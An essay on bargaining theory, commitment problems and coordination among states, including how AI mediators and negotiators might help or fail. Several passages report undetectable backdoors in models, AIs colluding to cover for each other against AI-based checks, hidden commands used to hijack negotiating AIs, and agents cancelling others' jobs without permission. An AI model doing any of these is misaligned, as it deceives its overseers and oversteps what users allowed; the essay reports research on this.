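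Assadi replies that the code may not reveal much. If future AIs resemble today's, they will consist mainly of enormous tables of numbers produced by training, which they may understand and control little better than people do their own brains. Handing over all those numbers might prove an AI's honesty no better than a brain scan would prove a person's.

Research on existing models mostly supports Assadi. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, so its account of its own process was wrong even for simple arithmetic. The researchers said their methods gave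 satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Lindsey later tested whether models could notice a concept that researchers had inserted into their internal activity. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed it about 20% of the time. This is more self-knowledge than many people would have expected, but a state would want much more before trusting an AI's assurance about its own future behaviour.

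In theory, an AI could show a rival all its code and still keep a secret way to betray it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a model can hide a trigger that changes its output. For some simple kinds of network, and under standard assumptions in cryptography, nobody could feasibly find the trigger even with access to every number in the model.

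Yudkowsky could still be right about much more advanced systems. Models have improved a lot since 2025, and they may get better at understanding one another. Assadi acknowledges that the most successful AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to understand, because others would then be more willing to deal with them.

AIs can also coordinate without understanding their own workings. Two copies of the same model can check that their weights match, which is the only kind of check Tennenholtz's simplest program requires. But rival states would probably use different models, and even identical copies may behave differently if one takes orders from Washington and the other from Beijing. Different AIs could instead write a short conventional program, prove how it would behave and give it control of something valuable. This seems more promising for exchanges of digital money than for treaties,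 because the program would have the same difficulty as a smart contract in verifying events outside the computer.

Even effective coordination between AIs might not benefit people. Duclaux and colleagues treat it as a danger because several AI safety methods rely on one AI to check another, and the two might instead agree to cover for each other. Their finding that transparency helps programs cooperate is therefore also a reason to limit what some AIs can learn about one another.

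### Binding threats

Any device that can bind a state to a promise can also bind it to a threat. Fearon points out that this might sometimes prevent a war. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 75% instead of 80%. A will later leave B only 0.15, so B can get at most 1.15 from peace and will still fight now, since it expects 1.3 from doing so. But suppose B can bind itself to fight later unless A gives it 0.33. A would expect 0.65 from that war, so it would rather give B 0.33 and keep 0.67. B can then get as much as 1.33 from peace and has no reason to attack.

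But A can do the same. If A binds itself to fight unless it keeps 0.8, and B's machine is set to fight unless B gets 0.33, the demands add up to 1.13 when there is only 1 to share. The machines would then start a war that both governments would have preferred to avoid. Each state also has a reason to bind itself before the other does, which leaves less time to discover that their demands conflict.

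Threats can also support very unequal agreements. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the two-state table, that minimum is 1. A could submit a program that cheats 60% of the time if B's program always shows restraint, and always cheats if B submits anything else. If B accepted, A would average 4.2 and B would average 1.2. B would get at most 1 by refusing, so it would do better to accept, although an equal agreement would have given it 3.

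A threat works only if the other side knows about it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for launching a nuclear counterattack even if a first strike had killed the country's leaders. The Soviet government kept the system secret, so Perimeter could do little to deter an American attack.

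## How differing preferences block agreement

Two states that can inspect each other's bases and bind themselves to a treaty still have to agree on its terms. They may disagree about who gets what, which of several good deals to choose, or what kind of future is worth having.

In the earlier example, the two states are disputing how to divide an oilfield, and both would prefer any split within the bargaining range to war.

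States can fail to agree because they prefer different deals, even when any of the deals would benefit them all. Suppose states A and B need a common plan for radio frequencies so that their broadcasts don't interfere. One plan is worth 4 to A and 2 to B, the other is worth 2 to A and 4 to B, and using different plans is worth nothing to either. Once they have settled on a plan, neither gains by departing from it, so they need no inspectors or penalties, but until then each has a reason to hold out for its favourite. If each insists on its favourite two-thirds of the time, neither can do better by changing its odds, but they end up with the same plan only four times in nine. Each then averages about 1.3, less than the 2 it would have got by accepting the other's plan. Choosing the plan by coin toss would give each an average of 3.

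The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied real disputes of this kind in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). States made lasting rules for sharing radio frequencies because they all suffered from interference, but the more powerful states largely got the rules they preferred. States made no comparable rules about photographing other countries from space, because a state with satellites didn't need anyone's cooperation to take pictures.

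People who want different futures may have no common project. Assadi gives the example of a socialist and a conservative who each pay to distribute political pamphlets. Suppose each has £1,000, and a pamphlet costs £500 to prepare and £1 a copy to print. Working separately, they print 500 copies each. Two socialists could share the cost of preparing a single pamphlet and print 1,500 copies, but the socialist and the conservative can't, because neither wants to spread the other's ideas. If their pamphlets cancel each other out, both would do better to print nothing and give the £2,000 to a hospital, but each would then be tempted to print a few in secret.

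Partial compromises are sometimes possible. The research organisation Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two people each own a galaxy. One cares about pleasure and the other about freedom, and each could adjust their own galaxy to include some of what the other values. But even if both galaxies were almost perfect by both standards, each owner would have only about twice as much of what they wanted as before. A hundred owners with different ideals would probably find no design that satisfied them all.

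Dividing territory works only if each side can ignore what happens in the other's territory. Someone who just wants to live without digital workers could accept a region that has none. But someone who thinks that editing minds to make them obedient is as bad as slavery would object to it anywhere, so no border would satisfy them.

### The limits of free bargaining

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would find every deal that benefited them all. The standard illustration, which comes from another economist, James Meade, is a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's apple trees. Suppose one more hive would cost the beekeeper 5 a year, after honey sales, and bring the apple-grower 8. If the grower pays the beekeeper 6 or 7 a year to keep the hive, both gain without any government intervention.

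Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, calls the Coase theorem one of the most influential and controversial ideas in post-war economics. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, noted that some economists concluded from it that governments need to do little, while others thought it a tautology. Assadi uses it as a diagnostic tool, treating a war as a reason to look for the obstacles that kept the two sides from a bargain.

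Private information is one such obstacle, even between people who have no quarrel. The apple-grower may not know that the hive costs 5. If he offers the full 8, he gains nothing, so he offers less, and if he guesses too low, the beekeeper refuses. Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, points out that the deal can also fail if she names the price, because she will be tempted to ask for too much.

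Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no rules for voluntary bargaining can avoid this loss completely. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for the item. It applies when the ranges of possible values overlap, so that neither can be sure a sale is worthwhile, and when nobody else puts in money.

In their main example, each person's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer values the item more in half of all cases, and if every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average gain would be 1/6. The best that voluntary rules can achieve comes from a simple procedure. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. With *s* for the seller's value and *b* for the buyer's, it is in their interest to name these prices:

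seller's price = ⅔*s* + ¼

buyer's price = ⅔*b* + 1/12

If the item is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. There is no sale, although a price of 0.5 would have benefited both. In general, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. The average gain is 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum possible. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but they are the ones with the smallest potential gains.

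A subsidy could fix this, but it would have to be large. Neither side has a reason to lie if the buyer's price depends only on the seller's value and the seller's payment depends only on the buyer's value. With values of 0.4 for the seller and 0.6 for the buyer, the buyer would pay 0.4 and the seller would receive 0.6, so someone else would have to supply the missing 0.2, which is the entire gain from the sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the average subsidy would have to be at least 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade.

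### What compulsion adds

A government could do better without spending anything, because it can make people take part. In 1979 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described schemes that make honesty worthwhile and need no subsidy, but leave some people worse off than if they had stayed at home. In the example above, one such scheme gives the item to whoever reports the higher value and makes the buyer pay the seller

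¼ + (*b*² − *s*²)/2

whether or not the item changes hands. Each side does best by reporting honestly if the other does, so every worthwhile sale happens. But a buyer who values the item at only 0.1 will hardly ever get it, and still pays about 0.09 on average. Buyers with values below about 0.41 expect to lose, as do sellers with values above about 0.59, and they would all refuse to take part if they could.

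| Arrangement | Average total gain | Who would refuse to join |
|---|---|---|
| Both values are public | 1/6, or about 0.167 | Nobody |
| Best voluntary rules | 9/64, or about 0.141 | Nobody |
| Fixed price of ½, take it or leave it | 1/8, or 0.125 | Nobody |
| Compulsory scheme | 1/6, or about 0.167 | About 41% of buyers and 41% of sellers |

States, like buyers and sellers, can refuse a deal. Even with perfect weapons inspection and unbreakable contracts, they would miss some worthwhile agreements because each tried to get slightly better terms. A world government could impose those agreements, though some states would lose by them.

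The parties can partly avoid this problem by agreeing to a scheme before they learn their own values. At that point, the buyer and the seller each expect about 0.083 from the compulsory scheme and 0.070 from the best voluntary one, so both would agree to be bound by the compulsory one. States could similarly adopt standing rules for settling disputes before they knew which disputes would arise. Maskin defends judging schemes by what the parties expect beforehand, arguing that over time everyone will sometimes be on one side and sometimes on the other. But a state that expected to lose its first big case could withdraw, so the rules would last only if the parties had solved the commitment problem.

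The theorem also has limits. If both sides are certain that a deal is worthwhile, they can fix a price between their values and trade every time. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists other exceptions, including markets with many buyers and sellers, and some cases in which a third party can balance the payments. Figueroa (2026) observes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that treaties also cover several connected issues. A state may therefore be able to give way on one and gain on another.

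Having many participants helps only when those who don't pay can be excluded. Maskin shows that private contracts among many beekeepers and apple-growers come close to the ideal outcome if each beekeeper can control which trees her bees visit. If she can't, a grower who refuses to sign gets nearly the same pollination for free. Maskin proposes that the government give beekeepers the right to charge everyone who benefits, at the rate set in the contract. A country that cuts its carbon emissions has no such right to charge the other countries that benefit.

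### When the most eager actor decides

Agreement is also difficult when one actor can impose an outcome on everyone else. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem, in contrast to free-riding. His example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally, lowering average temperatures by about half a degree for a year or two. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites a rough estimate that offsetting this century's projected warming would cost $8 billion a year. At that price, any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody stopped it.

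Suppose five countries with equal populations want different amounts of cooling: 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10 units. If each can add particles and none can remove them, the country that wants 10 gets its way. Following Weitzman, assume that a country loses 0.75 for each unit above the amount it wants and 0.25 for each unit below, because too much geoengineering seems more dangerous than too little.

| Amount of cooling | Total loss to the five countries |
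|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 24.75 |

Here the free driver makes the group far worse off than if nobody had the technology. Weitzman proposes a vote in which an increase needs three-quarters of the world's population and a decrease needs one-quarter. Four of the five countries would vote to go from 0 to 1, which is enough, but only three would vote to go from 1 to 2, so the vote settles on 1, the best amount. He proves that this works in general if the required majority matches how much worse it is to do too much than too little. A three-quarters rule suits a case where too much is three times as bad as too little.

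Weitzman calls his own proposal naive, and it relies on strong assumptions: that all countries have the same relative dislike of too much and too little geoengineering, and that outvoted countries accept the result. He also assumes that counteracting another country's geoengineering is difficult. Other countries might have more influence than this suggests, because the particles fall from the atmosphere within a couple of years and the country releasing them would have to keep replacing them. That would give its neighbours time to impose sanctions or threaten its aircraft. They would not have that time if the technology spread by itself after a single release, as an engineered organism might.

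A similar problem can arise among people who want exactly the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of altruists who could each take an action that affects everyone. Each acts on their own judgement of whether it would do good. Someone will usually be more optimistic than the rest, so the group acts too often. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

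If 20 actors each have an independent 5% chance of deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

To keep the chance that anyone in the group acts down to 5%, each actor's chance of acting would have to be about a quarter of 1%. He Jiankui, for example, edited human embryos when nearly all of the many laboratories with the necessary skills held back.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which an actor gives weight to the fact that others in the same position have declined to act. The objection is that many good things began with someone who ignored the majority. According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle. The principle seems most reasonable for actions that nobody can undo, because an actor who waits can still act later.

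### When everyone has a veto

Requiring every state to consent prevents rash action but also makes it hard to act at all. If 20 states decide independently and each has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that they all accept it is only 36%.

| Number of states (out of 20) that must be in favour | Chance of going ahead if each is 5% likely to be in favour | Chance of going ahead if each is 95% likely to be in favour |
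|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 15 | Almost 0% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 36% |

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Since 2009, Pakistan has blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, because a halt would leave India with an advantage. A veto also lets a state demand something in return for its consent, which encourages others to hold out too.

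A three-quarters rule avoids both errors in the table, but someone must be able to stop a minority that wants to go ahead or force an objecting minority to comply. The majority might manage this with sanctions in the case of geoengineering, but if the agreement is to give up a powerful weapon, the outvoted minority might include the states that nobody can coerce.

### Why shared moral aims go unfunded

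People may agree that something is good without any of them being willing to pay for it. Many people would like less poverty in distant countries, but each person's contribution makes little difference, so they may all prefer to spend their money on themselves. Economists use the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally.

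Forethought illustrates the possible gains with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations that all the owners value. Each owner values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times more than a galaxy of civilisations, so without an agreement nobody creates the civilisations. If everyone switched, there would be a million galaxies of civilisations, which each owner would consider a thousand times better than one galaxy of their own simulations. But each would do better still if everyone else switched and they did not.

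One possible solution is an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others do. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal voids it. Even if 1,000 people were each independently 99.9% likely to sign, the chance that all of them would sign is only about 37%.

Lowering the threshold brings back free-riding. Suppose that each of 1,000 people values a dollar of shared spending as much as one cent of their own, and that a contract takes $1 from each signatory if at least 900 sign. Success gives everyone a benefit worth $9. A person's signature decides the outcome only if exactly 899 others sign, and then signing gains them $8. If more sign, it wastes their $1. Forethought calculates that when everyone is equally likely to sign, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only about a third of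 the time.

Larger groups don't necessarily do better. If 100 million people each value a dollar of shared spending at a thousandth of a dollar spent on themselves, the contract almost always succeeds. If they value it at a hundred-thousandth, each person would still get $900 of benefit for $1 if the contract succeeded, but the chance of that is about 0.001%.

These results assume that everyone decides at once and is equally likely to sign. The organisers could instead name 900 people and require all of them to sign. Every signature would then be decisive, but a single refusal would again block the agreement. Forethought acknowledges that it has spent less time on contracts with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid. This could be a significant omission, because repeated interaction helps with other collective action problems.

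Forethought also considers paying signatories a small reward if the contract fails, and matching people's donations. The reward doesn't stop people from hoping that others will pay, and someone has to provide the matching money. A future mind that expected such a contract might even free-ride by editing itself to stop caring about the shared good, so that the organisers would leave it out and it could keep its money. The organisers might respond by promising to include everyone who had ever cared, but then each side would race to commit first.

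Forethought concludes that free-riding is "surprisingly hard to escape" and that taxation is the best approach it knows. Taxation requires governments, but not necessarily a world government. Suppose ten governments each ruled 100,000 of the million galaxy owners. If one government made all its citizens switch to the shared good, each of them would get 100,000 galaxies' worth of it, which they would value a hundred times more than their own simulations, even if the other nine governments did nothing. With more than a thousand equal governments, each would have too few citizens for them to benefit from switching alone. A few large states could therefore fund some shared aims without a treaty, though each would still prefer that the others fund them.

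States do tax their citizens to fund foreign aid, but they also free-ride on each other's contributions. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but only four of the main donor countries met it in 2024. Some of the shortfall may instead be because voters care less about foreign poverty than their governments claim.

Coordination may also change less than these models suggest. Forethought notes that people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their money to good causes, and rarely give more when they learn that their donations would achieve more. If future people behave the same way, a contract that multiplied the effect of each donation would not lead them to donate more.

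### AI mediators

AI might make it easier to find a deal. The best-known early test was Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and chose one by combining the rankings. The participants then criticised that statement, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions tended to move closer together.

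The advantage over people was modest, and the model is now old. The participants were members of the British public who gave up nothing by endorsing a statement and had no reason to hide what they wanted. This kind of mediator seems most useful for choosing between several good deals, where a proposal that nobody finds insulting can end the argument.

A better mediator would not remove the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite found, because their theorem already allows for one who hears both sides in confidence, makes no mistakes and charges nothing. Even then, the buyer and seller gain by misstating what the good is worth to them. An AI could do better only if it could check what the parties really wanted, bring in outside money, or force them to take part. Checking may be possible when a state's position depends on facts, such as the cost of closing a factory, but it is much harder when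 it depends on how much the state's leaders care.

A mediator that serves its owner's interests can also prevent agreements. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how a broker would maximize its profit from the same buyer and seller. It would let them trade only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 1/2, which would reduce the average combined gain, including the broker's profit, from 9/64 to 1/12. States that relied on one company's AI for their diplomacy might face a similar problem, with the company seeking influence instead of profit.

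AI could do more about the unilateralist's curse than about free drivers, because the curse is caused by mistaken judgements. If 20 laboratories each told a trusted system how dangerous they thought an experiment was, it could show them the average before anyone acted. If their errors were independent and similar in size, the average would be more than four times as accurate as a typical single estimate. Sharing estimates would not stop a free driver, who may know exactly what the action would do and still want it.

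### AI negotiators

People can also send AIs to negotiate for them. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reported on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators tended to do well, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants tried tricks that would not work on a person, such as hiding commands in messages to manipulate the other AI. A state would be very unlikely to let an AI sign a treaty if the other side might be able to hijack it this way.

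*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi et al., 2025) argued that AI agents could greatly reduce the costs of searching, negotiating and writing contracts, and make it practical to use market rules that require much more detail about what people want. It also expected new problems, such as too many agents making too many offers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) simulated a market of AI buyers and sellers and found that the buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received, so how quickly sellers responded mattered far more than quality.

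*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), the most direct recent evidence on separate agents, compared a single AI acting for everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. In its 77 scenarios, run with up to five recent models, users' requests competed for something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments, but left room for useful compromises. The teams did worse in all four settings, even when the agents could message one another.

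In one setting, four to sixteen researcher agents shared a budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team that could talk achieved 30%, and a team that could not talk achieved 7%. As teams grew, more agents did nothing. GPT-5.6-sol's agents took part 82% of the time in teams of four but only 25% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on the GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without permission, while Opus 5's never did.

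Some of these failures had little to do with conflicting preferences. In another setting, agents arranged a group order or booking in which one user had made a special request. The agent that placed the order had usually been sent the request but often hadn't read it before ordering. When the researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's teams honoured the request, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

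*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar failure among agents that all saw the same information. Groups of nine had to spread their requests well enough to complete eight jobs. Groups based on Gemini completed about five on average. Showing every agent the same number hardly helped, but showing each a different number raised the average to 7.25, probably because it gave identical agents a reason to make different choices. The draw for fishing sites at Alanya similarly gave fishers a reason to go to different sites.

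The most encouraging result for coordination without a government came from the shared-budget experiment. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to get the most value for the whole group. In some teams only the leader could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds of team beat leaderless ones at every size, and in groups of four or eight, leaders told to rank the jobs by value also beat the single coordinator. So even an adviser that could not compel anyone recovered much of the value that the separate agents had lost.

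States could set up such an adviser without giving up any authority, but they would be less likely to follow it than the agents in the experiment were to follow their leader. The agents had no strong reason to resist a leader who put someone else's job first, but a government told to give up a weapon for the good of the group would want to know who trained the adviser and what the government would get in return.

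## Whether preferences will become more alike

If people's preferences became more alike, they would have less to bargain over and less reason to cheat. Assadi considers several ways this could happen. Growing wealth could make resources less worth fighting over, and research could settle disputes about facts. Moral views could also converge, either because there is a moral truth to discover or because careful reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions.

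### Wealth and the appeal of fighting

The more money people have, the less they value an extra pound. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, whether from £100 to £200 or from £10,000 to £20,000.

Suppose an actor can have half of some total wealth *W* for certain, or fight for all of it and keep only 1 unit if it loses. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a fight with a chance *p* of victory is worth *p* ln *W*, while the peaceful half is worth ln *W* − ln 2. Fighting is tempting only when

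*p* > 1 − ln 2/ln *W*

which is about 85% when *W* is 100 and 92.5% when *W* is 10,000. Winning always doubles the actor's wealth, but losing costs more as *W* grows.

This means that rivals can be somewhat overconfident and still prefer not to fight. If *W* is 100, both sides will prefer to fight only if each thinks it has more than an 85% chance of winning, and at least one of them must then be badly wrong. This threshold rises with wealth only because the loser is always left with 1 unit. If losers kept 1% of the total, the threshold would stay at 85% however rich the world became. The argument therefore works best for wars in which the losers die or lose nearly everything.

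Ben Garfinkel's *Growth and Civil War* (2023), which Assadi quotes, says that prosperity makes neighbours more profitable to rob but also leaves people with less need of the loot. With logarithmic utility these effects cancel exactly, because taking the fortune of an equally rich neighbour always doubles one's wealth, and each doubling adds the same satisfaction. Garfinkel argues from empirical evidence that satisfaction levels off quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal as people get richer. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell reached a compatible estimate in *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), using surveys of happiness in more than 50 countries. On their figures, each time everyone's wealth doubles, the satisfaction from taking an equally rich neighbour's fortune falls by about 16%.

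Poor countries have more civil wars, but war also makes countries poor. To separate cause from effect, Satyanath, Miguel and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used changes in rainfall, which affect African harvests and can't be caused by war. In 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999, a fall of five percentage points in economic growth raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by half. Antonio Ciccone argued in 2011 that the result depended on unusually wet earlier years, and that the link disappeared in newer data. Even if the link holds, a farmer may join a rebellion after a bad harvest because he has little work to give up, not because he wants wealth more. We can also infer little about the effect of a century of growth from one bad year.

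*A Modern Peace?* (2016) offers another explanation for peace among industrialised states, which is that they gain more by investing at home than by conquering their neighbours. The difference could matter a great deal in the long run, because peace that depends on high returns from investment may not last when growth stops, whereas people who are peaceful because they have enough may stay that way.

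### Aims that grow with resources

Some aims don't have diminishing returns. A missionary who wants to save as many souls as possible may value the millionth as much as the first, and a utilitarian may feel the same about happy lives. For such an actor, all of *W* is worth twice as much as half of it, so fighting for all of it instead of accepting half becomes tempting when the chance of winning is about even.

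Many people have both kinds of aim. Suppose an actor gets logarithmic utility from its own consumption, plus 0.001 for each unit it gives to a cause. It keeps its first 1,000 units, because consuming each one adds more than 0.001, and gives the rest to the cause. The table shows how likely victory must be before the actor prefers to fight.

| Total wealth | Cares only about its own consumption | Cares only about the cause | Cares about both |
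|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 92.5% | 50% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 50% | 50% |

For the actor with both aims, growth first discourages war and then encourages it, because once its own needs take up only a tiny share of its wealth, it bargains like an actor with only the missionary aim.

War is still avoidable at that point. If fighting destroyed a fifth of the wealth, an actor that cared only about the cause would need a 62.5% chance of winning to prefer war to an even split. Rivals who agreed on the odds would therefore have a peaceful split that both preferred to fighting. But if each thought it had a 65% chance, they would fight, whereas rivals with the same beliefs who cared only about their own consumption would settle.

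In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that selfish aims can be insatiable too. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more galaxies than a rival, which they can't both do. They also doubt that wealth will make most people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion.

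The evidence from existing conflicts is also mixed. Rich countries fight less over resources than poor ones do, but they have more conflicts over other states' policies and regimes. Assadi adds that logarithmic utility describes present human psychology, so the argument from wealth may not apply to future minds that people or competition have shaped differently.

### Disputes about facts

A socialist and a conservative may both want less poverty and disagree only about which policies reduce it. If most political disputes are like this, better research could make people's policy preferences more alike without changing what they ultimately value.

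Experts seem to agree more as evidence accumulates. In *Views among Economists* (2013), Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl found that a panel of leading American economists broadly agreed on many questions, especially those with a large research literature. They found no sign that the panel split into liberal and conservative camps.

The public is harder to persuade. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 2017 that on stem-cell research and human evolution, Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political and religious lines than those with less. They found little such division over genetically modified food, so knowledge seems to divide people mainly on questions that have become tied to group loyalty. Americans' political positions have also moved further apart since 1988, although information has become much easier to find.

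Correcting a factual mistake may not change the attitude that went with it. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), showed people corrections of Donald Trump's claims about crime during the 2016 election campaign. His supporters' beliefs about crime became more accurate, but their opinion of him didn't change.

People who try to understand each other can still disagree widely. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither moved much during the project. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected one of the best of these to close only about a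 twentieth of the gap. The groups were much closer on a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%, so part of their dispute was about timing. If this dispute is typical of factual disagreements, research may take decades to resolve them, and an agreement on a fast-moving technology may not be able to wait that long.

New facts can also make agreement harder. Countries that don't know whether a warmer climate would help or hurt them might all accept a limit on emissions. A country that then learned it would benefit from warming would have less reason to keep to it.

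Forethought also warns that present agreement may be shallow. Nearly everyone values health, for example, because it helps with almost any other aim, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support a vaccine. But with enough technology, the first might want to create beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might consider almost worthless.

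### Whether people would find and follow a moral truth

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is correct and people can discover these truths by reasoning, future societies might agree about morality much as physicists agree about atoms.

Philosophers have not yet agreed on ethics. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of the profession, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% rejected it or leaned against it. They were almost evenly split between theories that judge actions by their consequences (31%), by duties (32%) and by the character they express (37%). They might disagree because ethics is too hard for human brains. Forethought quotes Nick Bostrom's comparison of great philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and expects that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than anyone can now.

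Past moral progress offers some hope, since many societies have abandoned slavery and given women legal rights. But Forethought gives explanations for this progress that don't involve anyone discovering a moral truth. Liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win major wars, and their values may also have suited industrial economies. If so, the trend might not survive an economic change such as human labour losing its value. Many oppressed groups also won their rights by protesting and going on strike. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

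Even if everyone learned the moral truth, they might not act on it. Externalists in moral philosophy think a person can sincerely believe an action is wrong without feeling any less inclined to do it. Internalists think moral belief necessarily brings some motivation, but even if they are right, people might avoid learning a truth that would make them give up something they enjoy, much as they avoid lectures about donating to charity. Forethought expects a true moral theory to strike most people as strange, which would make either problem worse.

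In Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust's survey of American professors, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), 60% of ethicists said it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, not clearly fewer than the 45% of professors outside philosophy. Moral arguments can have some effect, though. In a 2020 experiment by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, some students had a class discussion about the ethics of eating meat. The share of their campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, but stayed at 52% for students who discussed a different topic. A treaty that relied on moral conviction would probably need a larger effect, especially if it required its members to give up military power.

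### Whether reflection would lead to the same place

Subjectivists think that what is good depends on people's attitudes, so there is no independent truth to discover. Assadi notes that people might still converge if they reflected with full information and no errors in reasoning. Human beings have a lot in common, so some of their moral differences might disappear.

Forethought thinks people's preferences would be more likely to move apart. They may be similar now because humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, and more reflection could lead people to different views. Reflection also involves choices that logic doesn't settle, such as how much to trust intuitions and how far to depart from one's original values. If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 unrelated questions, they have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them. Shared human psychology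 would make their answers less independent than this calculation assumes, but people who later redesigned their own minds would share less of that psychology.

Some people would also reject the results of reflection. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner who suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer favour their partner over a stranger. Few people would decide against buying the present for that reason.

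Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to create a future nearly as good as possible. Multilateral coordination requires much less agreement than that. States with different ideals can restrain a technology together if they all prefer restraint to unchecked competition. Reflection could also make agreements easier without settling ethics, because partial sympathy for a rival can remove the temptation to cheat.

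### What surveys show about values

Robin Hanson's blog post *World Value Drift* discusses a 2024 analysis of the World Values Survey, which has tracked moral and social attitudes around the world since 1981. The researchers selected 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves of the survey up to 2022. They used answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice, and measured how far apart the countries' average answers were in each wave.

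Countries' average answers moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, especially those about tolerance and personal freedom. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In Australia, the share of people who listed obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

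The set of countries changed from wave to wave, which could have created a false trend, so the researchers checked 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values became more distinct between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not significantly more so after that, so divergence may have slowed.

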